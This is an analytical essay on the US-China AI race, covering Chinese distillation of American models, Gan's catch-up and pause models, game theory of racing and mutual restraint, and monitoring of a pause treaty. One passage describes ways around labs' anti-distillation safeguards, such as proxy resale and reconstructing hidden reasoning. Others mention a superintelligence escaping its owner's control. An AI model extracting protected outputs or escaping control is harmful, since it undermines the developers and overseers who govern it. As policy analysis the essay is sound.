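The evidence is better on how much distillation happens than on how much it helps. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that Anthropic had caught three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. ChinaTalk attributes a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. These counts come from Anthropic, which is lobbying Congress to outlaw the practice.

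Distillation is attractive because it replaces an expensive step. American labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many ways to solve a problem and learns from the ones that work. A lab that trains its model on those solutions skips much of the search. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. A much larger model that already performs almost as well as the one it copies has less to gain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, adds that the gains depend on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much compute it has to train on them.

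Some researchers think people exaggerate the benefit of distillation. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a good starting point, and that the large gains come from the lab's own reinforcement learning afterwards. Labs distil because it is much cheaper than paying human experts to write examples, and China has plenty of experts it could pay. If Beren is right, losing access to Claude would raise Chinese labs' costs and delay them somewhat, but the gap would not come close to doubling.

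Chinese labs also benefit from knowing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has done something, others put effort into doing it too. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. A leader can't prevent this by guarding its outputs, but its rivals learn less this way when it makes fewer breakthroughs.

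Chips are the largest American contribution to Chinese AI. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, yet China can use about a tenth as much as the United States. China gets the computing power it doesn't produce through approved sales, smuggling, front companies that order chips from foreign factories, and rented data centres. The White House asserts that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained Kimi K3, then China's best model, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

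### What the labs have done about distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning their models produce before answering. They also run programs that flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back. Anthropic charges for requests that its model refuses on suspicion of distillation, so failed attempts are expensive. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and that the measures may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

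Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around this, and ChinaTalk describes several. A Chinese grey market resells access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some resellers also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions. It may also be enough for one lab to succeed in copying a model, because, as CNAS (2026) notes, other Chinese labs can then distil freely from the copy.

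Hiding a model's reasoning does least to prevent copying in programming. When Claude works as a coding agent, it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, so the customer can record everything it does. A Chinese lab can run the code to check it, then train its own model further with reinforcement learning. Of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, about 13 million came from one company, MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding. This is a problem for pacing because AI research is mostly software work, and a model that programs well on its own can help build its successor.

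China's big technology companies may depend less on distillation than its start-ups do. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil* argues that start-ups distil because they lack data, whereas the giants have plenty of their own. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of distillation, which suggests that at least one giant also finds it worthwhile.

### Limiting research or delaying releases

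If the United States limited its labs' research, they would lose some of their lead, though ChinaTalk thinks they would lose less than the size of the cut suggests. By IFP's rule, halving their compute would shorten a 13-month lead by about three months. The rule is based on labs that have had different amounts of compute for years, so it may not apply well to a sudden cut. But Chinese labs would also have less new American work to learn from, and ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably keep some of its lead.

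Delaying releases might set the United States back even less. Suppose Chinese labs gain six months of progress by following American models. If American labs delay their releases by an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the gap between the best models on each side may hardly change. ChinaTalk suggests it might even widen. American companies would lose revenue, though their customers would not necessarily turn to Chinese labs. Longer delays could also be politically awkward, because people who compare only released models might think China was catching up when it was not.

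### How long a stopped leader would stay ahead

Gan models how a follower closes the capability gap, G, if the leader stops completely. Each month, the follower's own research narrows the gap by a fixed amount, a. Diffusion, which is whatever the follower learns from the leader's work, closes a fixed share, d, of the gap that remains. The gap therefore shrinks by a + dG per month.

To find out when it reaches zero, add a/d to the gap. The sum, G + a/d, shrinks at a rate of exactly d times its own size, so it decays exponentially. It starts at G + a/d and has fallen to a/d when the follower catches up. The time this takes is the natural logarithm of the ratio between those two values, divided by d:

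catch-up time = (1/d) × ln(1 + u), where u = dG/a

The number u is the ratio between the follower's two sources of progress at the moment the leader stops. If u is 1, the follower is learning as much from the leader as from its own research.

A follower that was keeping pace with the leader was moving at speed a + dG, so it needed G/(a + dG) months to cover a distance equal to the gap. This time is the raw lead. The catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. When u is close to zero, this ratio is close to 1, and a follower six months behind catches up in about six months. When u is 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × ln(4.9)/3.9, or almost exactly 2, so the same follower needs about twelve months.

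The extra time comes from the follower having less to copy as it catches up. If the leader is 100 points ahead, with a six-month raw lead and u at 3.9, the follower starts by gaining about 16.7 points a month, 3.4 from its own research and 13.3 from the leader's. It covers 69 points in the first six months, but the last 31 take another six. By the end, it is gaining little more than what its own research adds.

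The twelve months are an assumption, however. Gan took both the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose numbers are judgements, and solved for the u that fits them. In the full version of his model, where AI also speeds up research, diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and it depends heavily on the inputs. In the simple version, with the catch-up time still at twelve months, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the raw lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. Gan says the calibration is illustrative.

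IFP's figures allow a rough check of Gan's twelve months. If China's own resources put it 13 months behind, it should reach today's American frontier in about 13 months even if it learns nothing more from American labs. It can't get there in much less than 6.5 months, because that is how long it takes now, when it can keep learning from new American models. A halt would therefore give the United States somewhere between 6.5 and 13 months, provided that China's compute kept growing as before. Gan's figure is towards the optimistic end of this range.

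### How slowly the leader can go

In Gan's model, a leader that slows down without stopping is never overtaken if it still moves faster than the follower could through its own research alone. As the follower gets closer, it has less to copy, and its own research is too slow to close the rest of the gap. If the leader slows below the pace of the follower's own research, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader finishes first.

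In the example with the 100-point gap, a leader that drops to half speed still gains 8.3 points a month, well above the follower's own 3.4. The gap shrinks towards 37 points and stays there. This is much better for the leader than the simple arithmetic at the beginning, which assumed that the follower would keep up the leader's old pace. But because the gap is smaller, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of twelve if the leader later had to stop.

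The overtaking threshold can look very low. In Gan's calibration, the leader at full speed spends half its compute on research, and the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader can match the follower's speed with less than 2% of its usual research compute, or under 1% of its total compute.

This result depends almost entirely on the diffusion share, which is how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The table varies that share while keeping the follower six months behind. The catch-up times are Gan's, and the last column shows the threshold his formula gives for each case.

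| Follower's initial progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Compute the leader must spend on research to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 0.9% |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 3.6% |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 9% |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months | 25% |

The leader could halve its research compute and stay ahead even in the bottom row, where the follower learns nothing from the leader. But nobody knows which row describes China, so planning on the top row would be unwise.

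The model also contains a warning about how to slow down. The modeled period runs from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe during this period if the leader races alone. This figure also comes from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan calls it the upper end of a range. If a follower races too, the chance is 80%.

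Two safety rules reduce the leader's own risk of catastrophe but increase the global risk when there is a rival. The first slows development whenever risk exceeds a monthly ceiling. It lowers the leader's own chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65% but raises the global chance from 80% to 97%. The second makes researchers use AI models that are some months out of date. It lowers the leader's own chance to 68% and raises the global chance to 87%.

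Both rules slow the leader mostly late, when the systems are most capable and most dangerous. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability scale, which a leader at full speed gets through in the last three months. A leader that slows down there gives the follower time to catch up, and the follower learns about safety only half as fast. The world then spends longer with two very dangerous projects. A steadier rule, under which the leader spends 5% of its compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout, does much better, reducing the global chance of catastrophe to 41%.

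These results assume that the first country to finish somehow makes the other's project safe too, which is why delay near the end is so harmful. Anyone who doubts that assumption has little reason to trust the exact ranking of the rules. It still makes sense for the leader to do most of its slowing early, while the follower is further behind. Gan also asks when two countries would agree to pause together, but these results don't depend on an agreement.

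### What could make China faster

The most obvious objection is that Chinese labs are good at research. Chan told Congress that distillation can't fully explain their progress, and gave examples of original work. DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computing and memory needed for attention, the operation a model uses to relate the parts of a text to one another, and other Chinese labs have adopted it. Moonshot built a model that handles very long texts much more efficiently. More than half of the world's top AI researchers, judging by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, though many of them work in America.

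ChinaTalk replies that labs with more compute can run more experiments, so there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to innovate faster. Chinese labs also publish their efficiency methods, which American labs then use. This argument is persuasive for the past few years, but less so for a long slowdown in which American labs run fewer experiments.

Being cut off could also push Chinese labs towards more original work. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, paraphrasing him as saying that copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. In Gan's terms, a lab that follows Zhang's example gives up some d now, hoping for a larger a later. That combination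 is worse for a leader that plans to slow down.

China might also pool its compute in one national project while American labs kept competing with each other. Parrack estimates that an American lab's 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, which fits the square-root rule that Gan uses. Under the same rule, four equal Chinese labs would double their speed by combining, which would cancel that advantage. But the United States has several such labs, and according to the Hindustan Times, its technology giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. Pooling would therefore be most dangerous if American labs had cut their research to a small fraction of their compute. In the extreme case, Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months.

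A rival could close the gap overnight by stealing the leader's model weights. IFP judges that a well-resourced state can already do this and that AI companies can't prevent it. Neither Gan's formula nor the estimates in months account for theft, because they treat diffusion as gradual. Theft is a danger whether or not the leader slows, though, and a leader that races ahead has more for others to steal. Parrack thinks pacing would help by giving labs time to improve their security. A thief would also need chips to run the stolen model, and China would still have far fewer of them. But if the model could do AI research by itself, the leader might lose its head start for good.

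Finally, a rival may speed up when it sees a chance to win. Gan's model can't capture this because it assumes the follower runs at full speed from the beginning. China's spending suggests that it may be holding back somewhat. But it probably couldn't speed up much within a year or so, because more money wouldn't quickly get it more advanced chips. Chinese factories can't buy the best chipmaking machines, and their older equipment produces many faulty chips. On the other hand, American breakthroughs have made Chinese labs try harder, as ChatGPT did with DeepSeek, and a slowdown would produce fewer of them.

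Washington could also extend its lead before it slowed down. In Gan's model, halving diffusion adds about three months to the catch-up time, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds a month and a half. Anthropic claims that action against distillation and chip smuggling could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, though the company would benefit commercially from such action.

Premise 3 is probably false for a slowdown of about a year in which American labs keep doing a fair amount of research, but probably true for a complete halt that lasts much longer. How much the United States can slow down before the premise becomes true will probably change over time. Chan cites a report that Chinese chipmakers hope to raise their output of advanced wafers, the discs from which factories cut chips, from 20,000 a year to 100,000 within one or two years. He also thinks that export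 controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later. If so, the United States can slow down with less risk now than in several years.

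## When restraint serves a state's own interest

According to premise 4, a country that holds back while its rival races does worse than if both race, even after counting the risks of racing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is useful because anyone who uses it has to say how much worse. That depends on a few numbers that nobody knows well.

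### Racing and pausing as a game

In Gan's example, two countries each choose whether to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over the future is worth another 4. A country that advances alone gets all the control, and otherwise the two share it equally. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would wipe out everything for both countries, and its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

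If both countries pause, each has a 90% chance of a payoff of 3, made up of 1 for survival and 2 for half the control. The expected payoff is 2.7, or 2.5 after subtracting the 0.2 lost by pausing. A country that breaks out, advancing while the other pauses, gets 3.2 by the same calculation, and the country left waiting gets 0.6. If both race, each gets 1.0.

These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by breaking out and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival races, the country gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. People who say a country can't slow down alone usually have something like this in mind. With these numbers, premise 4 is true, because 0.6 is less than 1.0.

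Suppose the chance of catastrophe when both race is 60% instead of 40%, all else equal. Racing against a rival that races then yields only 0.4, less than the 0.6 that waiting alone still yields, so premise 4 is false. Waiting alone becomes the better choice once the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 53%. Gan doesn't make this calculation himself, but it follows from his formula, as does every row of the table except his baseline.

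| Catastrophe if one races | Catastrophe if both race | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (baseline) | 40% (baseline) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 60% | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| 40% | 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Trust game |
| 40% | 70% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | Pausing is always better |

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If the AI race is like this, each country wants to race while the other yields, and even a leader who would eventually yield has good reason to say he won't. Trump's promises to stay ahead would then be poor evidence of what he would do.

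The race becomes a trust game once the chance of catastrophe from one country racing alone passes 34%. Each country would then rather pause if the other does, because racing alone would leave it worse off than a joint pause. It would still rather race if the other races, so its choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With the numbers in the table, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. In a game of chicken, by contrast, a country should pause only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will race.

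The formula leaves out the benefits of better AI, which politicians in both countries care about. Each country's expected payoff is 1.5 higher in a joint pause than in a race. If stronger AI added more than that to the expected payoff from racing, both countries would prefer a race to a joint pause, however much they trusted each other. Gao Wen's "development is paramount" seems to reflect this preference, as does Reagan's refusal to stop nuclear testing.

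When the risk of disaster accumulates slowly, two rivals can both do better by being careful, even if recklessness pays more in every round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 each, while two reckless players can expect 68 each, multiplied by the chance that they avoid disaster. Both therefore do better by being careful once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. A government that compares itself with its rival year by year could easily miss this long-term advantage.

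### How the models came to include trust

Early models of an AI race were about the neglect of safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described developers who decide how much safety to give up for speed. Competition pushes them to give up more, and knowing a rival's progress can push them further. In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how the danger in a similar race between states depends on what each state knows about the other's capabilities and on how decisive the race is. In both models, rivals are most tempted to cut corners on safety when their capabilities are close.

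In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who favour a race to superintelligence, that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. They argue that such a race would endanger its winner too. A rival that held the same beliefs might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and it would probably have improved too quickly for anyone to develop good controls. Even if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

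According to one analysis, the race is a trust game. In its example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back unless it is at least 89% sure that its rival will race.

Another example in the same paper points the other way. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It regards a Chinese victory as no better than a catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with its own survival would build, so a 20% suspicion is enough to start a race. The example differs from the table in how much victory is worth. In the example, a country that wins and keeps control has simply succeeded, while in the table racing alone is worth a fifth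 of joint restraint. Whether a government sees a trust game therefore depends on whether it thinks it could win, keep control of the system and remain the kind of country it wanted to protect.

Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in a trust game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. An executive in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same answers, since he too would prefer that nobody raced. To tell the two games apart, we would need to know whether he would stop if everyone else had stopped and nobody could see what he did.

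### Pausing together and pausing alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control of a superintelligence would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interest. Their paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. Readers can check the algebra, but the choice of assumptions deserves some suspicion.

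The model has four variables:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is measured against a safe victory, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how unsure everyone is that superintelligence can be built and what it would take. The more uncertainty there is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

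In this model, each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win, only less often, so "pausing" looks more like very careful development than a ban.

These variables produce four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, both prefer to pause together, but each would race if it expected the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

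Two thresholds for the harm a catastrophe would cause determine which world the states are in. A state that can count on its rival to pause will pause too once the harm passes the first threshold. The threshold for pausing alone while the rival races is much higher. The table gives both thresholds for two equally capable states, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Cost needed to pause together | Cost needed to pause alone |
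|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes everything) | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 (winner takes everything) | Moderate (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If the winner takes everything, a cost of 1.6 means that catastrophe is worse than defeat by 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory. Anyone who thinks human extinction is much worse than Chinese dominance will put the cost above 1.6, and may well put it above 8.9. Armstrong and his co-authors could not get this result, because in their model a state facing a completely hostile rival has no reason to fear catastrophe more than defeat.

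However, the result depends heavily on the 15% risk. If officials thought that racing carried a 1% risk and gained them just as much speed, the threshold for pausing together would rise from 1.6 to about 38. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a pause is probably about the size of this risk and has little to do with China.

A lead makes it easier to pause alone. One example is a leader that would win 88% of the time if both states behaved alike. When uncertainty is low and the winner takes everything, this leader should pause once the cost passes about 1.4, even if the follower races, because it would still win 62% of the time. The follower keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those figures, the leader should pause even though the follower will not, which is the situation in Subversion. Above 3.6, the follower's best reply to a leader that pauses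 is to pause as well. A leader can therefore sometimes bring about a joint pause by moving first, but only if the follower also considers the cost high enough.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear is growing. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several countries founded. Most of this evidence predates 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The evidence also concerns Western opinion more than Chinese opinion. Premier Li's warning about losing control is better evidence about Beijing, although it doesn't show how much the government would give up.

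### What winning would be worth

Gan says no evidence guides his values for survival and control, yet they matter as much as the risks. If the two values are swapped, so that survival is worth 4 and control 1, and the baseline risks stay the same, a joint pause is worth 3.85 and breaking out of it 3.2, while waiting alone is worth 3.0 and racing against a racer 1.9. Pausing is then better whatever the rival does, and it remains better as long as control makes up less than about half of the total value. The case for racing therefore depends on the winner gaining something close to a decisive advantage.

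*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before attacking it. Its supporters assume that somebody can build AGI soon, that controlling it brings a decisive advantage, that it matters enormously who has it, and that a rival is racing or will. They also argue that AGI could cure diseases and make countries rich, so every year of delay postpones these benefits. In their view, a slowdown would delay safety research too, because safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones and may soon need them as assistants. They add that if AI starts improving itself quickly, a short lead could become a very long one.

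Even a government that doesn't want to dominate anyone may reasonably prefer to build AGI itself if it expects that somebody will, particularly if it thinks it would be more careful than its rival.

The weakest step in the argument is from AGI to a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. This is a serious objection when people measure the American lead in months. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and factories can't expand as fast as software improves. A rival that fell behind could also steal the leader's models or disrupt its work.

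They accept that rapid self-improvement might create a large lead anyway, but they point out that a government has a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI. The faster the improvement, the more likely the government is to lose that control. This makes it hard to be confident that a state would both gain a huge lead and keep control of its AI, though it doesn't rule out a decisive advantage, and they call none of their objections conclusive.

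Even an advantage that isn't decisive can harm the states that lack it. A state with somewhat better AI might win more of its disputes, steal more secrets or dominate more markets. But other countries can resist it together and catch up later, whereas nobody can recover from extinction. If the advantage is only this large, a significant risk of losing control of AI is much harder to justify.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument by changing the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. They begin with 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 when both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the 2 to 1 to account for the dangers of racing, and the 4 to 3 to account for doubts about decisive advantage. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing still yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Their argument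 against racing therefore does not refute premise 4 for anyone who is sure of premise 2.

The authors take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They say that no rival is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so. The history of nuclear testing only partly supports this, since the rivals that followed another state's restraint already had reasons to stop. The authors give a better reply in a footnote, where they mention that extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance. If it is, racing against a rival that also races could leave a state worse off than holding back alone, and the game becomes chicken.

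### Fear of falling behind

A country can also bring about the race it fears. In a security dilemma, one state's attempt to make itself safer threatens another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to expect a severe security dilemma over AI. A government can count a rival's planes and missiles, but the available tests measure AI capability poorly, so each side can easily overestimate the other. If officials also believe that AI could improve suddenly, they may fear a rival that looks harmless today. They would then be quicker to act in a crisis, for example over Taiwan and its chip factories.

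American statements give China good reason to worry. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In an essay that year, which Katzke and Futerman quote, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. To readers in Beijing, this suggests that an American lead would be permanent.

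Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. The spending figures fit this. But Leonard Dung co-wrote their paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the preprint on the four worlds, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three also face the difficulty that a government can't observe its rival's motives, since an ambitious rival and a frightened one may both build data centres as fast as they can.

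A slowdown reduces a rival's fear only if the rival sees it as restraint. Beijing did not see Amodei's proposal, which came with tighter chip controls, as restraint. China would need more time to catch up under those controls, but in a trust game they also make it harder to persuade China that the United States would be content with a joint pause.

### Restraint that depends on the rival

A two-by-two table leaves out short pauses. In Gan's simulation, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause of the same length. If the leader pauses alone for longer, the follower overtakes it, while a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. These figures again assume that the first country to finish makes the other's project safe. Without that assumption,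 the risk is 94% after the leader's 12-month solo pause and 79% after the 24-month joint pause.

A longer pause therefore has to be conditional, and each country needs to discover cheating while it can still respond. In Gan's agreement game, two countries decide how much to spend on monitoring, and then each either complies or secretly advances. If monitoring reveals cheating in time, the honest country can restart, and both are back in a race. Otherwise, the cheater gets the full benefit of its secret advance. If the follower cheats, the paused leader has to find out before the follower catches up.

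A country that complies gets a payoff of 2.5, before paying for monitoring. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and 3.2 if it doesn't, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches 32%. Suppose monitoring reveals cheating an average of *m* times a month, and the honest country has *w* months to respond. The chance of detection in time is then 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is about 0.383. With 12 months to respond, *m* has to be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

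Monitoring must also cost each country no more than the country gains from a joint pause. That gain is 1.5, and Gan assumes that monitoring costs 27 times *m*, so *m* can be at most 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the honest country has at least 6.9 months to respond.

The time to respond to cheating gets shorter during the pause, even if both countries comply and the gap between their models stays the same. They keep installing chips, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power from the beginning. In the example, computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up, one that waits a year needs 8.6, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. After 18.9 months of the pause, the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than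 a pause is worth to either country.

The date of 18.9 months depends on values Gan chose for illustration, and he says it does not estimate how long a treaty would last. The calculation assumes that the leader can restart immediately and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
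|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's time to respond also shrinks | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |

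The growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring matter most. If an agreement also stopped the growth of computing power, as a limit on chip production might, the time to respond should stay roughly constant. Without such a limit, negotiators would have to tighten monitoring as the pause went on or agree to end the pause early.

Governments would probably demand much better detection than 32%, because a country that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of succeeding. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for in the example. The game also leaves out the danger that inspections expose a country's defences. But a breakout in the example isn't as decisive as the payoffs imply. A follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes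 first.

A more basic problem is that the threat to restart has to be credible. It is credible in the baseline game, where the payoff is 1.0 for racing against a rival that cheats and 0.6 for waiting. In the chicken game, waiting has the higher payoff, so a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to let it continue. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. Fear of catastrophe makes a joint pause more valuable but makes the threat to restart less credible.

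Gan encounters this problem when he uses his simulation's risks in the game. With an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the threat to race if the other side cheats becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 28% chance, the threat is credible from the beginning, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately. Real governments could punish cheating in other ways, such as economic sanctions, so a pause may not need a credible threat to race.

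Fudenberg and Koh study a race that can end without punishment. They model two companies, though they say the model may also apply to the United States and China. Each stops for good at some point, and the danger comes from whichever has the more advanced technology. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If both can see a stop immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, one can stop and expect its rival to follow, which ends the race. If they learn of a stop too slowly, both may race until disaster.

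Trust matters separately from monitoring. Suppose each company suspects that the other will keep going whatever it sees. Both always race to disaster when trust is low, but rarely do when it is high. At levels of trust in between, either can happen, and somewhat faster monitoring can make things worse because each company is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop. Better inspection would therefore not be enough for Washington and Beijing if each believed that the other would never stop.

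### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to slow AI research. In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

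An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but it can't reveal a secret training run. Talks can do more if the two countries are in a trust game, since both then want the same outcome and each mainly has to convince the other that it does. In a prisoner's dilemma, promises mean little without monitoring. Trump's and Gao's public remarks suggest that both sides may still prefer a race to a pause, in which case they don't yet have much to negotiate.

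Countries could still prepare for a time when they are more worried. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list work countries could share without limiting their own AI, such as safety techniques, ways to prevent misuse and verification methods. Verification looks like the best place to start, because in Gan's example halving the cost of monitoring lets a pause last more than a year longer.

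## The nuclear deterrence analogy

People on every side of the AI debate invoke nuclear weapons, but in support of three different arguments. The monopoly argument is that a country has to build superintelligence because it could not tolerate a rival having it alone. The deterrence argument is that two countries with powerful AI will keep each other in check, as the superpowers did in the Cold War. The arms control argument is that enemies who managed to limit their nuclear weapons can also limit AI. These arguments rely on different parts of nuclear history, so one can be sound while the others are not.

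### What the American monopoly bought

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. American intelligence had thought 1953 was the most likely date. Even so, the monopoly lasted four years, several times as long as most estimates of the American lead in AI.

In those years the Soviet Union put communist governments in power across eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin for almost a year and built its own bomb. In July 1948 the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the ones sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade went on for another ten months, until an airlift defeated it. Fear of the bomb may have kept Stalin from doing worse, such as invading western Europe, but nobody knows whether he wanted to.

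The monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had so few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and 13 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. Few Americans wanted another war, either. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while it still had no bomb, to make it accept international control of atomic energy, but President Truman never did so.

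Supporters of an AI race can fairly reply that the four-year monopoly on the bomb was harmless because Americans held it, and that Stalin might have used it quite differently. No evidence can settle this. But even the atomic bomb needed factories, aircraft and years of production before it could decide a war between great powers, and a lead of a few months in AI would leave little time for any of that.

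### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

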